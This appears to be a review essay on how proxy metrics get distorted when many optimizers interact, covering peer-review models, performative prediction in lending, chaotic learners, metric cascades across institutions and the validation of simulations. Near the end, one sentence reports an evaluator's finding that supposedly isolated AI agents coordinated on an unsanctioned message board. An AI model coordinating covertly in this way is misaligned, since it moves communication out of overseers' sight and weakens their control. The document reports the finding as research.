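In the simulations of laboratories, labs change while the standard for publication stays the same. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the standard change too. The model was developed in response to AI systems that write and review papers, but its equations apply equally to people. Authors either write papers designed for acceptance or do riskier exploratory research. Reviewers either check papers carefully or rely on superficial signs of quality. In both groups, the approach that brings greater rewards becomes more common.

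Let x be the share of authors who write for acceptance and y the share of reviews that are superficial. In the main example,

authors' gain from writing for acceptance = 0.4y − 0.1

reviewers' gain from reviewing superficially = 0.4x − 0.2

Authors do better by writing for acceptance once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial. Reviewers do better by reviewing superficially once more than half of authors write for acceptance, because these easier papers add to the reviewing workload. There are two stable outcomes, a good one in which everyone explores and reviews carefully and a bad one in which everyone writes for acceptance and reviews superficially. Which one the community reaches depends mostly on where it starts, but also on the speed of adjustment. Out of 1,681 starting points, 462 led to the good outcome when reviewers adjusted at a quarter of the baseline speed, and 642 did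 when they adjusted at four times that speed.

Journals accept 65 percent of submissions in either outcome, so the number of publications does not distinguish between them. The scientific value of the accepted work is 40 percent lower in the bad outcome because the model assumes that a paper written for acceptance is worth 60 percent as much as an exploratory one. If it were worth 20 percent more than an exploratory paper, the same behaviour would increase scientific value. The model therefore explains how a community could get stuck in the bad outcome, but does not provide evidence of how much scientific value would be lost.

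A small reform is not enough to escape the bad outcome. Independent careful reviews are certain to reverse it only if they cover more than 75 percent of submissions, because authors do better by writing for acceptance whenever more than a quarter of reviews are superficial. A temporary reward for careful reviewing can also work if it lasts until the new habits can persist without it. When 80 percent of authors and reviewers started with the bad habits, a reward of 0.3 had to last 43 units of model time to keep those habits from returning.

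The good outcome can disappear when papers written for acceptance become faster to produce. Under careful review, an exploratory paper gives its author an average net payoff of 0.45, and a paper written for acceptance gives 0.35. If authors can write two papers for acceptance in the time that one exploratory paper takes, they get 0.70, so writing for acceptance has the higher payoff even when every reviewer is careful.

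## Prediction systems that retrain on data the others have changed

Prediction systems can affect one another through their data. For example, banks use models to forecast which borrowers will default. The forecasts influence the interest rates that borrowers pay, the rates influence who defaults, and the banks then train new models on the results. Researchers call it performative prediction when a deployed model changes the data on which its developers later train and judge it.

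### One bank and its own data

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a lending model can change its data. Borrowers whom the model rates as risky may have to pay more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Applicants may also rearrange their finances to get a better rating, which is a case of Goodhart's law. But the data can shift even if nobody tries to game a measure, as when drivers all take the route an app forecasts to be fastest and congest it.

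As an illustration, suppose that a bank makes the same forecast θ for every borrower and charges more when θ is higher, so that

default rate = 6% + 0.4θ.

The bank's first model, trained on old data, forecasts a default rate of 6 percent. Once the bank uses it, 8.4 percent of borrowers default. A model retrained on these results forecasts 8.4 percent, and 9.4 percent default. With further retraining, the forecasts approach 10 percent, where the forecast matches the default rate.

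A model is stable if no other model would have a lower error on the data it causes, so retraining leaves it unchanged. The stable forecast here is 10 percent. A model is optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data it causes. If the error is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0, the stable forecast has an average error of 0.09, while a forecast of zero has an average error of 0.06. Forecasting zero underestimates the default rate, but it keeps interest low and defaults rare, and rare events are easier to predict.

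Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other. A developer can check whether a model is stable by retraining it once, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing what data every other possible model would have caused.

### Several banks with the same borrowers

Now suppose that every borrower has a loan from each of n banks, and that each bank's forecast adds to the default rate as before:

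default rate = 6% + 0.4 · (sum of the banks' forecasts).

With two banks, retraining still converges, but to a default rate of 30 percent instead of 10. With three banks, the forecasts rise from 6 percent to 13, 22 and then 32 percent in the first three rounds of retraining, and reach 100 percent after eight.

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, prove a general condition under which retraining converges. It uses three quantities:

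- α is how sharply a bank's loss rises as its model moves away from the best one for fixed data
- βᵢ is how strongly a change in the data changes the correction that training makes to bank i's model
- γᵢ is how far bank i's data shift when the banks' models, taken together, change by one unit.

If the loss functions are smooth and

ρ = √( Σᵢ (βᵢγᵢ/α)² ) < 1,

there is exactly one stable combination of models. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by ρ or less.

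If all banks have the same α, β and γ, ρ is √n · βγ/α, so βγ/α has to be below 1/√n, which is 0.1 with 100 banks. The sensitivity γ can also rise with the number of banks. In the lending example, γ is 0.4√n because all the banks' forecasts affect the same borrowers. This makes ρ equal to 0.4n, so the condition ρ < 1 holds for at most two banks.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose instead that nine banks form a ring, and each bank's data depend only on its neighbour's forecast, with a strength of 0.4. Then ρ is 1.2, yet retraining converges, because every deviation shrinks to 40 percent of its size as it passes to the next bank. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, give a condition that accounts for who affects whom. They build a matrix whose entries measure how strongly each party's model can move each other party's best response, and prove that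 retraining converges if the matrix's spectral radius (its long-run amplification factor) is below 1. The radius is 0.4 for a ring of any size and 0.4n for the shared borrowers.

Mahrous and Di Pietro construct cases above the threshold of 1 in which any learner that relies on its own observations keeps accumulating losses for a long but limited period, but they don't claim that every system above the threshold behaves this way. The threshold is hard to check in practice because each entry of the matrix is a causal effect. A recession, for instance, could change two banks' models at once and make it look as if one had influenced the other.

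Stability also differs from a Nash equilibrium, at which each bank accounts for its own effect on the data instead of taking the data as given. When two banks in the lending example account for this effect, it is an equilibrium for both to forecast zero, with 6 percent of borrowers defaulting, and another for both to forecast 100 percent, with 86 percent defaulting. Narang and colleagues leave open how stable points and Nash equilibria generally compare with the best joint outcome, a comparison made in ordinary games using the price of anarchy.

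### Chaos when learners update too fast

In the lending example, forecasts push outcomes towards themselves. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study forecasts that push outcomes away. Their learners, which could be hedge funds predicting a price, all predict the same outcome from the same features. Each learner i has an influence λᵢ, such as the size of its capital, and

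outcome = baseline − Σ λᵢ · (prediction of learner i) + noise.

A learner predicts with a weighted average of the features. After each round, it multiplies each weight by exp(−η · g), where g is how fast the error rises with that weight, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The learning rate η sets the size of these corrections.

Under some regularity conditions, Piliouras and Yu prove that for any given influences, the learners converge to the stable point if their learning rates are small enough and not too different from one another. In this model the stable point is also optimal. Piliouras and Yu also prove that, with two features, the learners' behaviour becomes chaotic at any shared learning rate, however small, once their total influence L = Σλᵢ is large enough. This is Li–Yorke chaos, which means there are uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them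 repeatedly come arbitrarily close together but never stay close.

One of their simulated settings can show the role of numbers. There are two independent features with variances of 3 and 7, and all the learners start with the same weight p on the first feature. It then changes according to

p′ = p / ( p + (1 − p) · exp[20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7)] )

and the stable value is 0.7. Let η be 0.05 and let every learner have an influence of 1, so that L equals the number of learners, n. Close to the stable value, each round multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − 0.21(1 + n).

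| Learners | Gap multiplied by | Long-run behaviour of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | approaches 0.70 steadily |
| 8 | −0.89 | overshoots every round but slowly approaches 0.70 |
| 9 | −1.10 | ends up alternating between about 0.57 and 0.83 |
| 14 | −2.15 | chaotic |

Starting from 0.20, a single learner's weight goes to 0.40, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.66 in successive rounds. With fourteen learners, it goes to 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47. If the fourteen start from 0.201 instead, their path stays within 0.01 of the original one for eight rounds, but by round 19 one path is at 0.30 and the other at 0.56.

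Each of the fourteen learners makes corrections that would be safe if it were alone, but they all correct the same error at once and so overcorrect. The weight settles only if η is below about 0.48/(1 + n), which is 0.24 for one learner and 0.03 for fourteen.

In this model, many weak optimizers are equivalent to one strong optimizer with the same total influence. One learner with an influence of 14 would be just as chaotic as fourteen learners with an influence of 1 each, and fourteen learners with an influence of 1/14 each would behave exactly like the single learner in the table.

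Chaos also accounts for only part of the extra prediction error. If the weight stayed at 0.70, a learner's average squared error would be 9.4 with one learner and 474 with fourteen. Together, the learners push the outcome far from their predictions, and they can't scale the predictions down because their weights must add up to 1. Chaos raises the average error over the first 20 rounds to about 650.

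Slower updating works here because the feedback is self-negating. It would not help the three banks, whose feedback is self-fulfilling. If they moved only part of the way to each new forecast, they would still reach 100 percent, but later.

### Stability on average

A different algorithm might help learners that don't settle, but only to a limited extent. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding a single stable model to high precision is as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game. Computer scientists doubt that either problem can be solved efficiently. The result holds even for one learner whose data shift linearly with its model.

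Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this obstacle by seeking a weaker form of stability. A learner's regret is its total loss minus the loss that the best single fixed model would have had on the same data. Many standard algorithms guarantee that average regret falls towards zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that if every learner uses such an algorithm, the history of deployed models becomes stable on average, meaning that using one fixed model throughout would not have noticeably lowered any learner's average loss on the data that occurred. The result holds for any number of learners, however strongly they affect the data.

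One of their examples has no stable model. A forecast above one half makes the outcome 0, and any other forecast makes it 1. A learner that retrains only on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If it retrains on all past outcomes, its forecasts approach one half, and the collection of forecasts is stable on average.

The fourteen chaotic learners come close to this kind of stability but don't reach it. Their weight averages 0.68 over the first 20 rounds, but it never comes within 0.08 of 0.70. On the same data, a fixed weight of 0.70 would have given an average error of about 630 instead of 650. This difference, the learners' regret, isn't guaranteed to disappear with a fixed learning rate, so the standard guarantees rely on corrections that get smaller over time.

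A second paper, Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), reduces the number of models a single learner must deploy. To get within ε of stability, a model with d parameters needs roughly d · log(1/ε) deployments, whereas with earlier methods the number grew as a power of 1/ε. This is useful for a company that can replace its model only a few dozen times a year. If ρ is at most 1, the learner can also average the parameters of these models to get a single stable model.

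Even when a learner's models are stable on average, the model in use today may be far from that average and may change again tomorrow. Stability on average is also judged by comparing each learner's models with alternatives only on the data that occurred. A different model would have caused different data, so this stability doesn't imply low error. Farina and Perdomo point to known cases in which a stable solution has the highest possible error on the data it causes.

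### Accurate forecasts of bad outcomes

Removing instability can leave distortion, a separate harm, in place. Prediction accuracy is a proxy. Suppose the goal G in the lending example is for borrowers to repay, ignoring the banks' interest income. Banks that pursued this goal directly would forecast zero and charge the lowest rate, and 6 percent of borrowers would default.

| Banks | Defaults after retraining | Defaults if banks aimed at repayment | Distortion (percentage points) |
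|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6% | 4 |
| 2 | 30% | 6% | 24 |
| 3 | 100% | 6% | 94 |

Retraining converges in all three rows. With three banks, the forecasts end up perfectly accurate because every bank predicts that everyone will default, and everyone does. No bank has any regret on these data. The distortion grows because each new bank adds an influence of 0.4. If the banks' total influence were fixed at 0.4, defaults would stay at 10 percent however many banks there were.

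Less accurate forecasts can serve the goal better. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest stabilizing a system by penalizing models that move away from a fixed reference, and note that this generally changes where the system settles. If the three banks give this penalty the same weight as prediction error and use 6 percent as the reference, their forecasts settle at 15 percent, while 24 percent of borrowers default. The forecasts are too low, but more borrowers repay than without the penalty.

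*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes the same conflict in hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then counts as a correct prediction. A model that predicts readmissions can prompt follow-up care that keeps patients out of hospital. Each readmission prevented this way counts as a prediction error, and if a developer retrains the model on these outcomes, it may learn to predict that similar patients are not at risk.

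## How a distorted metric spreads through a network

Prediction systems that retrain on shared data affect one another through the outcomes they cause. Institutions can affect one another more directly, by using one another's metrics. A university may judge job applicants by the journals that published their work, a ranking may score the university by its staff's publications, and a government may use the ranking to decide whose graduates get a visa. Braganza notes that the designers of a proxy have limited time and resources, so borrowing an existing metric often makes sense.

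At least three things can spread along such links: the errors in a borrowed metric, practices that raised a metric at another institution, and the choice of metric itself. An institution that copies its neighbours' choice of metric comes to judge success as they do.

Very few models deal with how a distorted metric spreads through a network. There seems to be no published simulation in which agents game one institution's metric and other institutions then rely on the result. The closest models come from research on supply chains, technology adoption and imitation, and each covers only part of the process.

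### Errors that pass along a chain

As an illustration, suppose that M₁ measures the goal, M₂ relies on M₁, M₃ relies on M₂, and so on. Each metric has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it, and each link adds an error that is independent of everything earlier. The correlations then multiply, so after k links

correlation between Mₖ and G = 0.9ᵏ

which is 0.59 after five links and 0.35 after ten. If everything is normally distributed, this is also the share of the possible gain in G that selection on Mₖ achieves. Ten links that would each lose 10 percent on their own therefore lose 65 percent together. A single metric would need an error variance about 31 times that of the first link to do as much damage. The loss is easy to miss, because anyone who checks a metric against the one it relies on finds a correlation of 0.9.

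The decline is slower or faster if the links add error in a different way.

| Error added at each link | After 1 link | After 5 links | After 10 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, in proportion to the spread of the previous metric | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Independent, always the same size | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| The same error again at every link | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

The last row would apply if, for example, every institution in the chain favoured famous universities. These correlations describe the whole pool of options. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the error has a thicker tail than the goal, M and G can even be negatively correlated among the top scores.

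Chains also exist inside organisations. In the sales department that John and colleagues describe, the number of calls is a proxy for revenue, and revenue is a proxy for profit, so each level's proxy becomes the goal of the level below. The threat of bankruptcy limits a failure far down such a chain only if the failure noticeably reduces profit and rivals don't share it. If every company counts calls, for example, doing so puts none of them at a disadvantage.

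### A supply chain as a substitute

The Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, is the closest thing to a simulation of a metric that organisations pass on. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next firm up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, so the other firms use the orders they receive as a proxy for customer demand. Deliveries take about two weeks, and firms pay for holding stock and for filling orders late.

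In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models play the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory for 25 weeks. They repeated the game 30 times with the same customer demand, so any differences between runs came from the models' decisions. With Qwen-3 4B, the cheapest and steadiest of three models, the retailer's orders varied little from run to run, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most.

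This amplification multiplies along the chain. If the variance of orders doubles at each step, the factory's variance is eight times the retailer's. The variation also grew over time, because an unusual order changes a firm's stock and backlog, which affect its later orders.

Letting the model answer 10 or even 100 times and using the most common answer didn't make the orders more stable. Long and colleagues conclude that the instability comes more from a poor ordering policy, such as overreacting to backlogs, than from random noise. Voting can't remove that flaw because the repeated answers share it.

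When all four firms knew what customers were buying that week, not just the proxy, total costs fell by 7 to 38 percent, depending on the model. The equivalent in the ten-link chain would be to let the last institution use M₁ directly, which would raise its metric's correlation with the goal from 0.35 to at least 0.81.

Other information had mixed effects. A five-week history of demand, with an analysis of its volatility, helped an older model even more than current demand did, but more advanced models did worse with it than with current demand alone. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes experiments with people in which sharing inventory information reduced the amplification without eliminating it. Inventory information helped the language models little and often made the swings worse.

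A spending limit for each firm cut costs by 3 to 41 percent, because a firm that ran out of stock could no longer panic and place a huge order. Limiting each party can therefore work well in a chain, because it stops one firm's overreaction from reaching the next.

Players in the Beer Game have no reason to distort the orders. The game can model institutions that overreact to an unreliable signal and pass the result on, but not institutions whose members manipulate the signal.

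### Errors that circulate in a loop

Links can also lead back to where they started. As a second illustration, suppose that several institutions rate the same universities and that each combines its own evidence with the others' ratings:

Mᵢ = (1 − a) · G + a · (average of the others' ratings) + uᵢ

The weight a is how much each institution relies on the others, and uᵢ is a new error that institution i adds. Subtracting G from both sides leaves an equation for the errors alone. For any pattern of weights, it is

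e = We + u, so e = (I − W)⁻¹u

where e lists the institutions' total errors, u lists their new errors, W contains the weight that each institution puts on each of the others, and I is the identity matrix.

If all the institutions add the same new error u, each ends up with an error of u/(1 − a), where a is the share of their input that they take from one another. The error doubles if that share is half and grows tenfold if it is nine tenths. At nine tenths, the error is only about halfway to its final size after seven rounds of updating.

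Independent errors grow less, but the loop makes them more alike. The table covers ten institutions whose new errors all have a standard deviation of 1.

| Weight on the others (a) | Final size of a common error of 1 | Standard deviation of each total error, if new errors are independent | Correlation between two institutions' total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.10 | 0.26 |
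| 0.9 | 10 | 3.28 | 0.92 |

Averaging the ten ratings cancels less of their error as the weight rises. By the formula for correlated judges, ten ratings with a correlation of 0.26 are equivalent to three independent ones, while ten with a correlation of 0.92 are equivalent to 1.1 because they contain nearly the same error.

These results apply to errors that an institution adds after combining its sources, for example by slightly raising every published rating to please the universities. An error in its own evidence enters its rating multiplied by 1 − a, the weight on that evidence. If all ten institutions have the same error in their evidence, the loop doesn't change the size of that error. If the errors are independent, borrowing reduces them by averaging, and with a weight of 0.9 on the others, each institution's total error is about a third as large as the error in its evidence.

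If the institutions keep updating, their errors settle for every u only if the spectral radius of W is below 1, as in the condition Mahrous and Di Pietro derived for retraining. If each institution's weights on the others add up to at most 1, the errors can diverge only if some group relies entirely on its own members' ratings. A shared error then grows by u in every round. One member with its own evidence prevents this if all the others rely on it, directly or indirectly.

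The linear form leaves out how people respond. Institutions may notice that a rating has drifted and give it less weight, which would shrink the error. But universities have more to gain from gaming a rating that many institutions use, so u may rise with the weights. Most ratings also have a maximum, which keeps the errors from growing indefinitely but makes the top universities indistinguishable.

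### Practices that others copy

Gaming can spread even if no institution borrows another's metric. Smaldino and McElreath mention that labs may copy the methods of prestigious labs. In their simulation, a new lab can copy any existing lab. In a network, agents copy only the neighbours they can observe, so the pattern of links affects how far a practice spreads.

Models of imitation differ in which neighbours influence an agent. In a threshold model, an agent adopts a practice once a large enough share of all its neighbours has done so. In performance-based imitation, the agent considers only neighbours that are doing better than it is, and adopts the practice once enough of them have.

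Almirall, Willmott and Cortés (2026), in *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades*, compare the two rules in a simulation of 1,000 firms over 100 periods. The practice that spreads is a digital technology, not a way of gaming a metric. Traditional firms grow by an average of 15 percent per period and digital firms by 150 percent, but growth varies much more among digital firms. Each firm watches four others on average. The typical firm adopts the technology when at least 70 percent of the relevant neighbours have it, and firms that adopt it keep it.

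Almirall and colleagues count a run as a cascade if at least half the firms adopt the technology, the share of adopters rises from 10 to 50 percent within 45 periods, and that share grows by at least 2 percentage points in at least one period. In the runs below, 1 percent of firms started with the technology and 10 percent were "misfits" with unusually low thresholds.

| How firms adopt | Median share of adopters at the end | Runs with a cascade |
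|---|---|---|
| At random, at a fixed rate | 50% | 0% |
| By the share of all neighbours | 1.2% | 0% |
| By the share of better-performing neighbours | 90% | 99% |

The contrast between the last two rows partly follows from the settings. A firm with four neighbours and a threshold of 70 percent needs three adopters if it counts all its neighbours, which is very unlikely when only ten firms in the network have the technology. A firm that counts only better-performing neighbours may have just one, and if that one has adopted, the share is 100 percent. When Almirall and colleagues required at least two successful adopters, cascades disappeared in this sparse network.

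### Where a cascade starts and stops

The pattern of links had a large effect on how often cascades happened, even though the number of links stayed the same. Cascades almost never happened when firms mostly watched the same local group. Rewiring links at random created shortcuts between distant firms, and the share of runs with a cascade rose to 48 percent when the researchers rewired 40 percent of the links and to 94 percent when they rewired all of them.

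In the network with 40 percent of links rewired, a few more early adopters also made cascades much more likely. Cascades occurred in 15 percent of runs that started with 3 digital firms out of 1,000, 43 percent with 5, and 93 percent with 10. In another experiment on the same kind of network, cascades occurred in 47 percent of runs when the first adopters were placed at random, 86 percent when they were the best-connected firms, and 16 percent when they were in one tight cluster.

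The firms' average willingness to adopt predicted the outcome poorly. Cascades occurred in 20 percent of runs when all firms had the same threshold, but in 86 percent when 5 percent of firms had low thresholds and the rest had slightly higher ones that kept the average unchanged. Misfits did not always have the largest effect, though. In one comparison that changed the thresholds by the same total amount, lowering every firm's threshold produced cascades in every run, while adding misfits produced them in 74 percent.

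Firms with more neighbours needed more examples before adopting. The median adopter had seen about 9 successful digital neighbours when firms watched 20 others, and about 25 when they watched 50. Cascades still happened reliably at these sizes but vanished once firms watched 100 or more. Almirall and colleagues connect this to limits on how many peers people can follow, but nothing in the adoption rule limits attention. A simpler explanation is that a firm with more neighbours is more likely to see traditional firms that are outperforming it, and these keep the digital share below the firm's threshold for adopting.

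We can apply the simulation to gaming by treating a firm's value as its metric M and digital technology as a trick that raises M. Firms that copy the firm with the highest M will then copy the trick, regardless of what it does to G. No firm has to search for the trick or understand why it works, and it can be enough for a few firms to discover it. A population of weak optimizers can therefore eventually behave almost as one strong optimizer would have behaved sooner.

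The comparison has limits. The technology spread only because its advantage was large. When digital growth was less variable, cascades occurred in none of the runs where digital firms grew 1.5 times as fast as traditional ones, and in 60 percent of the runs where they grew three times as fast. Many ways of gaming a metric give a smaller advantage. The technology's advantage also stays the same however many firms adopt it, whereas a false product claim loses most of its value when every rival makes one. Firms also often hide how they game a metric, so a neighbour may see the high score without learning how to reproduce it.

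### When popularity is part of the reward

Almirall and colleagues don't specify a goal that conflicts with a firm's success. *Imitation vs Serendipity in Ranking Dynamics* (De Domenico, Caccioli and colleagues, 2024) separates reward from social value, but its model has no network. In the simulation, 250 agents choose among 100 actions, which could represent fields of research. An agent's payoff is its skill at the chosen action multiplied by the share of agents choosing it. Each action also has a social value, which doesn't affect the payoff.

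An agent keeps its action with a probability equal to the payoff it yields. Otherwise it picks a new one, either at random or in proportion to popularity. When agents picked only by popularity, they all ended up on the same action. In about 20 percent of 1,000 runs, that action had below-average social value.

The simulation first assigns agents to actions in proportion to social value, so early popularity carries some information about the goal, and imitation preserves that information. If the agents started at random, popularity would be unrelated to social value, and the final action would be below average more often, about half the time.

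Even so, agents who mainly imitated produced a higher social benefit on average than agents who mainly chose at random, but their results varied far more between runs. Imitation commits everyone to one action, which may be valuable or worthless, while random choice spreads agents across both kinds. In a simplified version with two actions and equal skills of 0.5, one action comes to dominate only if agents choose at random in less than a third of their switches. Some independent exploration therefore protects a population from the worst outcomes, but the population also loses the benefit of agreeing on a good action.

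### Copying the measure of success

In all these models, agents never change the criterion by which they judge success. *Metamimetic Games Modeling Metadynamics in Social Cognition* (Chavalarias, 2005) lets them copy this criterion from each other too. An imitation rule in this framework uses a metric to score each visible agent and determines which traits to copy from the agents with the highest scores. The rule, including its metric, is itself one of the traits that agents can copy.

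Chavalarias illustrates this with two agents who play a repeated game. Each chooses C or D, and D earns more when the other plays C, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent has a rule for judging success, either by earnings or by conformity. An agent who judges by earnings copies the other's rule if the other earns more. A conformist copies the other's rule whenever the two differ in behaviour or rule. Both agents then use their updated rules to choose their behaviour.

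| Time | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C, judges by earnings | D, judges by conformity |
| After one period | D, judges by conformity | D, judges by earnings |
| After two periods | D, judges by earnings | D, judges by earnings |

At first, the agent who cares about earnings sees that the conformist earns more and so becomes a conformist. Meanwhile, the conformist sees that the other agent is different and starts to care about earnings. After another period, both care about earnings and play D.

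A state is an equilibrium if no agent would do better, by its own current criterion, in a neighbour's place. Of the 16 states, the four in which both agents have the same behaviour and the same criterion are equilibria. In two others, two conformists with different behaviours swap behaviours forever. The remaining ten lead to one of the equilibria. If agents occasionally make mistakes in copying, the pair spends almost all its time in the state where both play D and judge by earnings.

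In the model, a means can also become an end. Suppose an agent wants high earnings and notices that a conformist neighbour earns the most. If the agent can keep two criteria in mind, it conforms to earn more and can stop when conformity no longer raises its earnings. If it can keep only one, it adopts conformity as its criterion and no longer has a reason to check its earnings. Similarly, a university might start to count citations because successful universities do, and later treat citations as the purpose of research.

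This kind of copying can remove the protection that comes from using different metrics, but convergence isn't inevitable. *Meta-mimetism in Spatial Games* simulates agents who copy both their neighbours' behaviour and their neighbours' imitation rules. These rules favour copying the highest earner, common traits or rare traits. Starting from an even mix, the population settled into a state in which different rules and behaviours coexisted, and separate runs followed nearly the same path.

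Metamimetic games don't measure how much distortion results, because Chavalarias deliberately avoids defining a best outcome independent of the agents' own criteria. A modeller can add such an outcome measure, G. If G is the pair's total earnings in a prisoner's dilemma, the state that copying mistakes favour is worse than the equilibria in which both agents cooperate. With another G, the same state could be harmless. The modeller also has to list every possible criterion in advance, so the game can show how one existing metric displaces another but not how institutions invent a new one.

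## Assumptions the models share, and how far they have been tested

Chavalarias has to list every criterion of success before the game starts, and most of the other models make similar simplifications. They tend to assume a fixed and known goal, a single-number proxy, metrics that nobody revises, parties that don't communicate, and a fixed set of actions, with parameters chosen for convenience. Some of these assumptions make a crowd of weak optimizers look worse, and some make it look better.

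### A fixed goal and a single number

Measuring distortion requires specifying a goal, G. Braganza posits one, defined as whatever a society has agreed a competitive system should achieve, and argues that Goodhart's law makes no sense without a goal. That argument justifies positing some goal, but the comparison between many optimizers and a single one can depend on which goal is chosen.

In Cournot competition, G can be defined as the firms' total profit plus w times what customers gain from low prices. Ten firms then score much lower on G than one firm if w is 0 but higher if w is 1, and the ranking changes at a w of about 0.58. Two people who set w at 0.5 and 0.7 will therefore disagree about whether many optimizers are better than one, even if they agree on every fact about the market.

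Goals can also change over time, as the user's wants do in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's recommender simulation. Such a change can hide distortion. If a university comes to value citations for their own sake, its metric and goal coincide, so the distortion disappears by its new standard even though nothing has improved by the original one.

Most models also assume that each party tries to increase a single number. Braganza justifies this by arguing that competition requires a ranking, and a single number can represent any consistent ranking. In models with several metrics, having many optimizers often improves the outcome, because independent errors partly cancel.

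But a group with several metrics may not rank options consistently. Suppose three judges rank three options in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single score for each option can reproduce these majorities. If the judges hold a knockout and vote on each pair, the option that skips the first round always wins, so the draw determines the result.

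### Metrics that nobody revises

In most of the models, the metric stays in force however badly it performs. Real regulators sometimes change their metrics, which can start the treadmill that John and colleagues describe. But Braganza considers inertia common, noting that standardized tests and the journal impact factor remain in use despite widespread dissatisfaction.

The ability to revise the metric favours weak optimizers, because their damage arrives gradually. In the knockout of 1,024 outputs by metric A, the average G of the remaining outputs rises from 0.31 to 0.68 over the first three rounds, then falls to 0.63 in the fourth, 0.49 in the fifth and eventually 0.10. A regulator who checked G after every round would notice the decline in the fourth and could change the metric. If a single optimizer picks the best of 1,024 in one step, the regulator has no chance to see a decline before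 the final choice. This advantage of weak optimizers requires a regulator who can observe G at least occasionally.

Evaluators who adapt can also make things worse, as the increasingly superficial reviewers do in the peer-review model by Liu, Wang and colleagues.

### Parties that do not communicate

If all the parties in a game could communicate fully and make binding agreements, they would act as one optimizer, so the crowd would no longer do better or worse than a single strong optimizer. Users of the commons would then get the best total payoff, but competing firms would form a cartel, which would lower G if G counts customers' gains equally with profit.

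Partial agreements are harder to sustain. Suppose some of the ten users form a group that maximizes its members' joint payoff, while the rest continue to act alone. If five join, the total payoff rises from 33 to 49 percent of the maximum, but the outsiders take all the gain and each member gets half as much as before. Members benefit only if at least nine users join. Real groups can do better if they create institutions like those Ostrom describes.

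Designers can't assume that AI systems are isolated either. The independent evaluator METR found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that supposedly isolated agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

### A fixed set of possible actions

Modellers usually decide in advance what agents can do, so the agents can't invent new ways to raise a metric. Allowing invention tends to make a crowd more like a strong optimizer. If each agent has a 1 percent chance of discovering a particular trick in a year, a lone agent will probably need decades to find it, but there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 agents will find it within the first year. If the others can copy it, they will all soon have it.

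Invention can also overturn outcomes that depend on methods changing in small steps. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, laboratories stay careful because slightly less careful methods reduce their output. A new shortcut that took one laboratory straight to minimum effort would skip those methods, and other laboratories would copy it.

New actions can also serve the goal, but one that looks like an improvement may do harm once everyone uses it, as the extra connection does in Braess's road network. El and Zou relax the assumption of fixed actions by letting language models write any message, so the models could produce persuasive tricks that no researcher had listed.

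### Parameters chosen for convenience

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, describe a long-standing criticism of agent-based models that modellers often assume the agents' rules without a clear link to data or social theory. Game theorists similarly choose formulas that are easy to solve. In the commons game, the yield from each unit of use falls linearly, as 1 − X, but this formula doesn't come from measurements of any pasture or fishery.

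Suppose the yield is 1 − Xᵖ instead. When p is large, crowding barely reduces the yield until the resource is nearly full. At equilibrium, total use satisfies Xᵖ = N/(N + p), and the group gets the following shares of the best total payoff.

| Number of users | p = 1 (straight line) | p = 4 | p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 95% | 97% |
| 10 | 33% | 49% | 65% |
| 100 | 4% | 7% | 13% |

Larger groups do worse in every column, so that conclusion still holds when the formula changes, but the size of the loss depends on p. Ten users lose two thirds of the best total when p is 1, but only about a third when p is 10.

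### Four ways to test a simulation

The table is a small sensitivity analysis, in which a modeller varies the assumptions to see whether the result holds. A model can pass this test without resembling anything in the world. Larooij and Törnberg therefore distinguish such internal checks from external ones, which compare the model with outside evidence.

Modellers can bring in outside evidence by calibrating a model, which means setting its parameters from data, or by checking whether it reproduces a known pattern. Matching a known pattern is weaker evidence than it may seem, because several mechanisms can produce the same pattern and a modeller can keep adjusting the model until the pattern appears. Predicting new data is a harder test because the modeller can't adjust the model to fit results that nobody has collected yet.

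Larooij and Törnberg stress that all these tests must provide evidence about the mechanism the model is meant to explain. If a simulation is about how a platform's algorithm affects what people share, realistic writing by the simulated users is weak evidence that the simulation gets that effect right.

The table below sorts the main simulations by the most demanding test that their original studies report.

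| Most demanding test | Simulations |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | The laboratories of Smaldino and McElreath and of Stewart and Plotkin; Braganza's competing agents; the adoption cascades of Almirall and colleagues; the authors and reviewers of Liu and colleagues |
| Partial calibration | The job market of Kim and colleagues, which uses real CVs |
| Reproducing a known pattern | The Beer Game of Long and colleagues, in which orders vary more further up the chain, as they do with human players |
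| Predicting new data | The sales pitches of El and Zou, for the proxy only |

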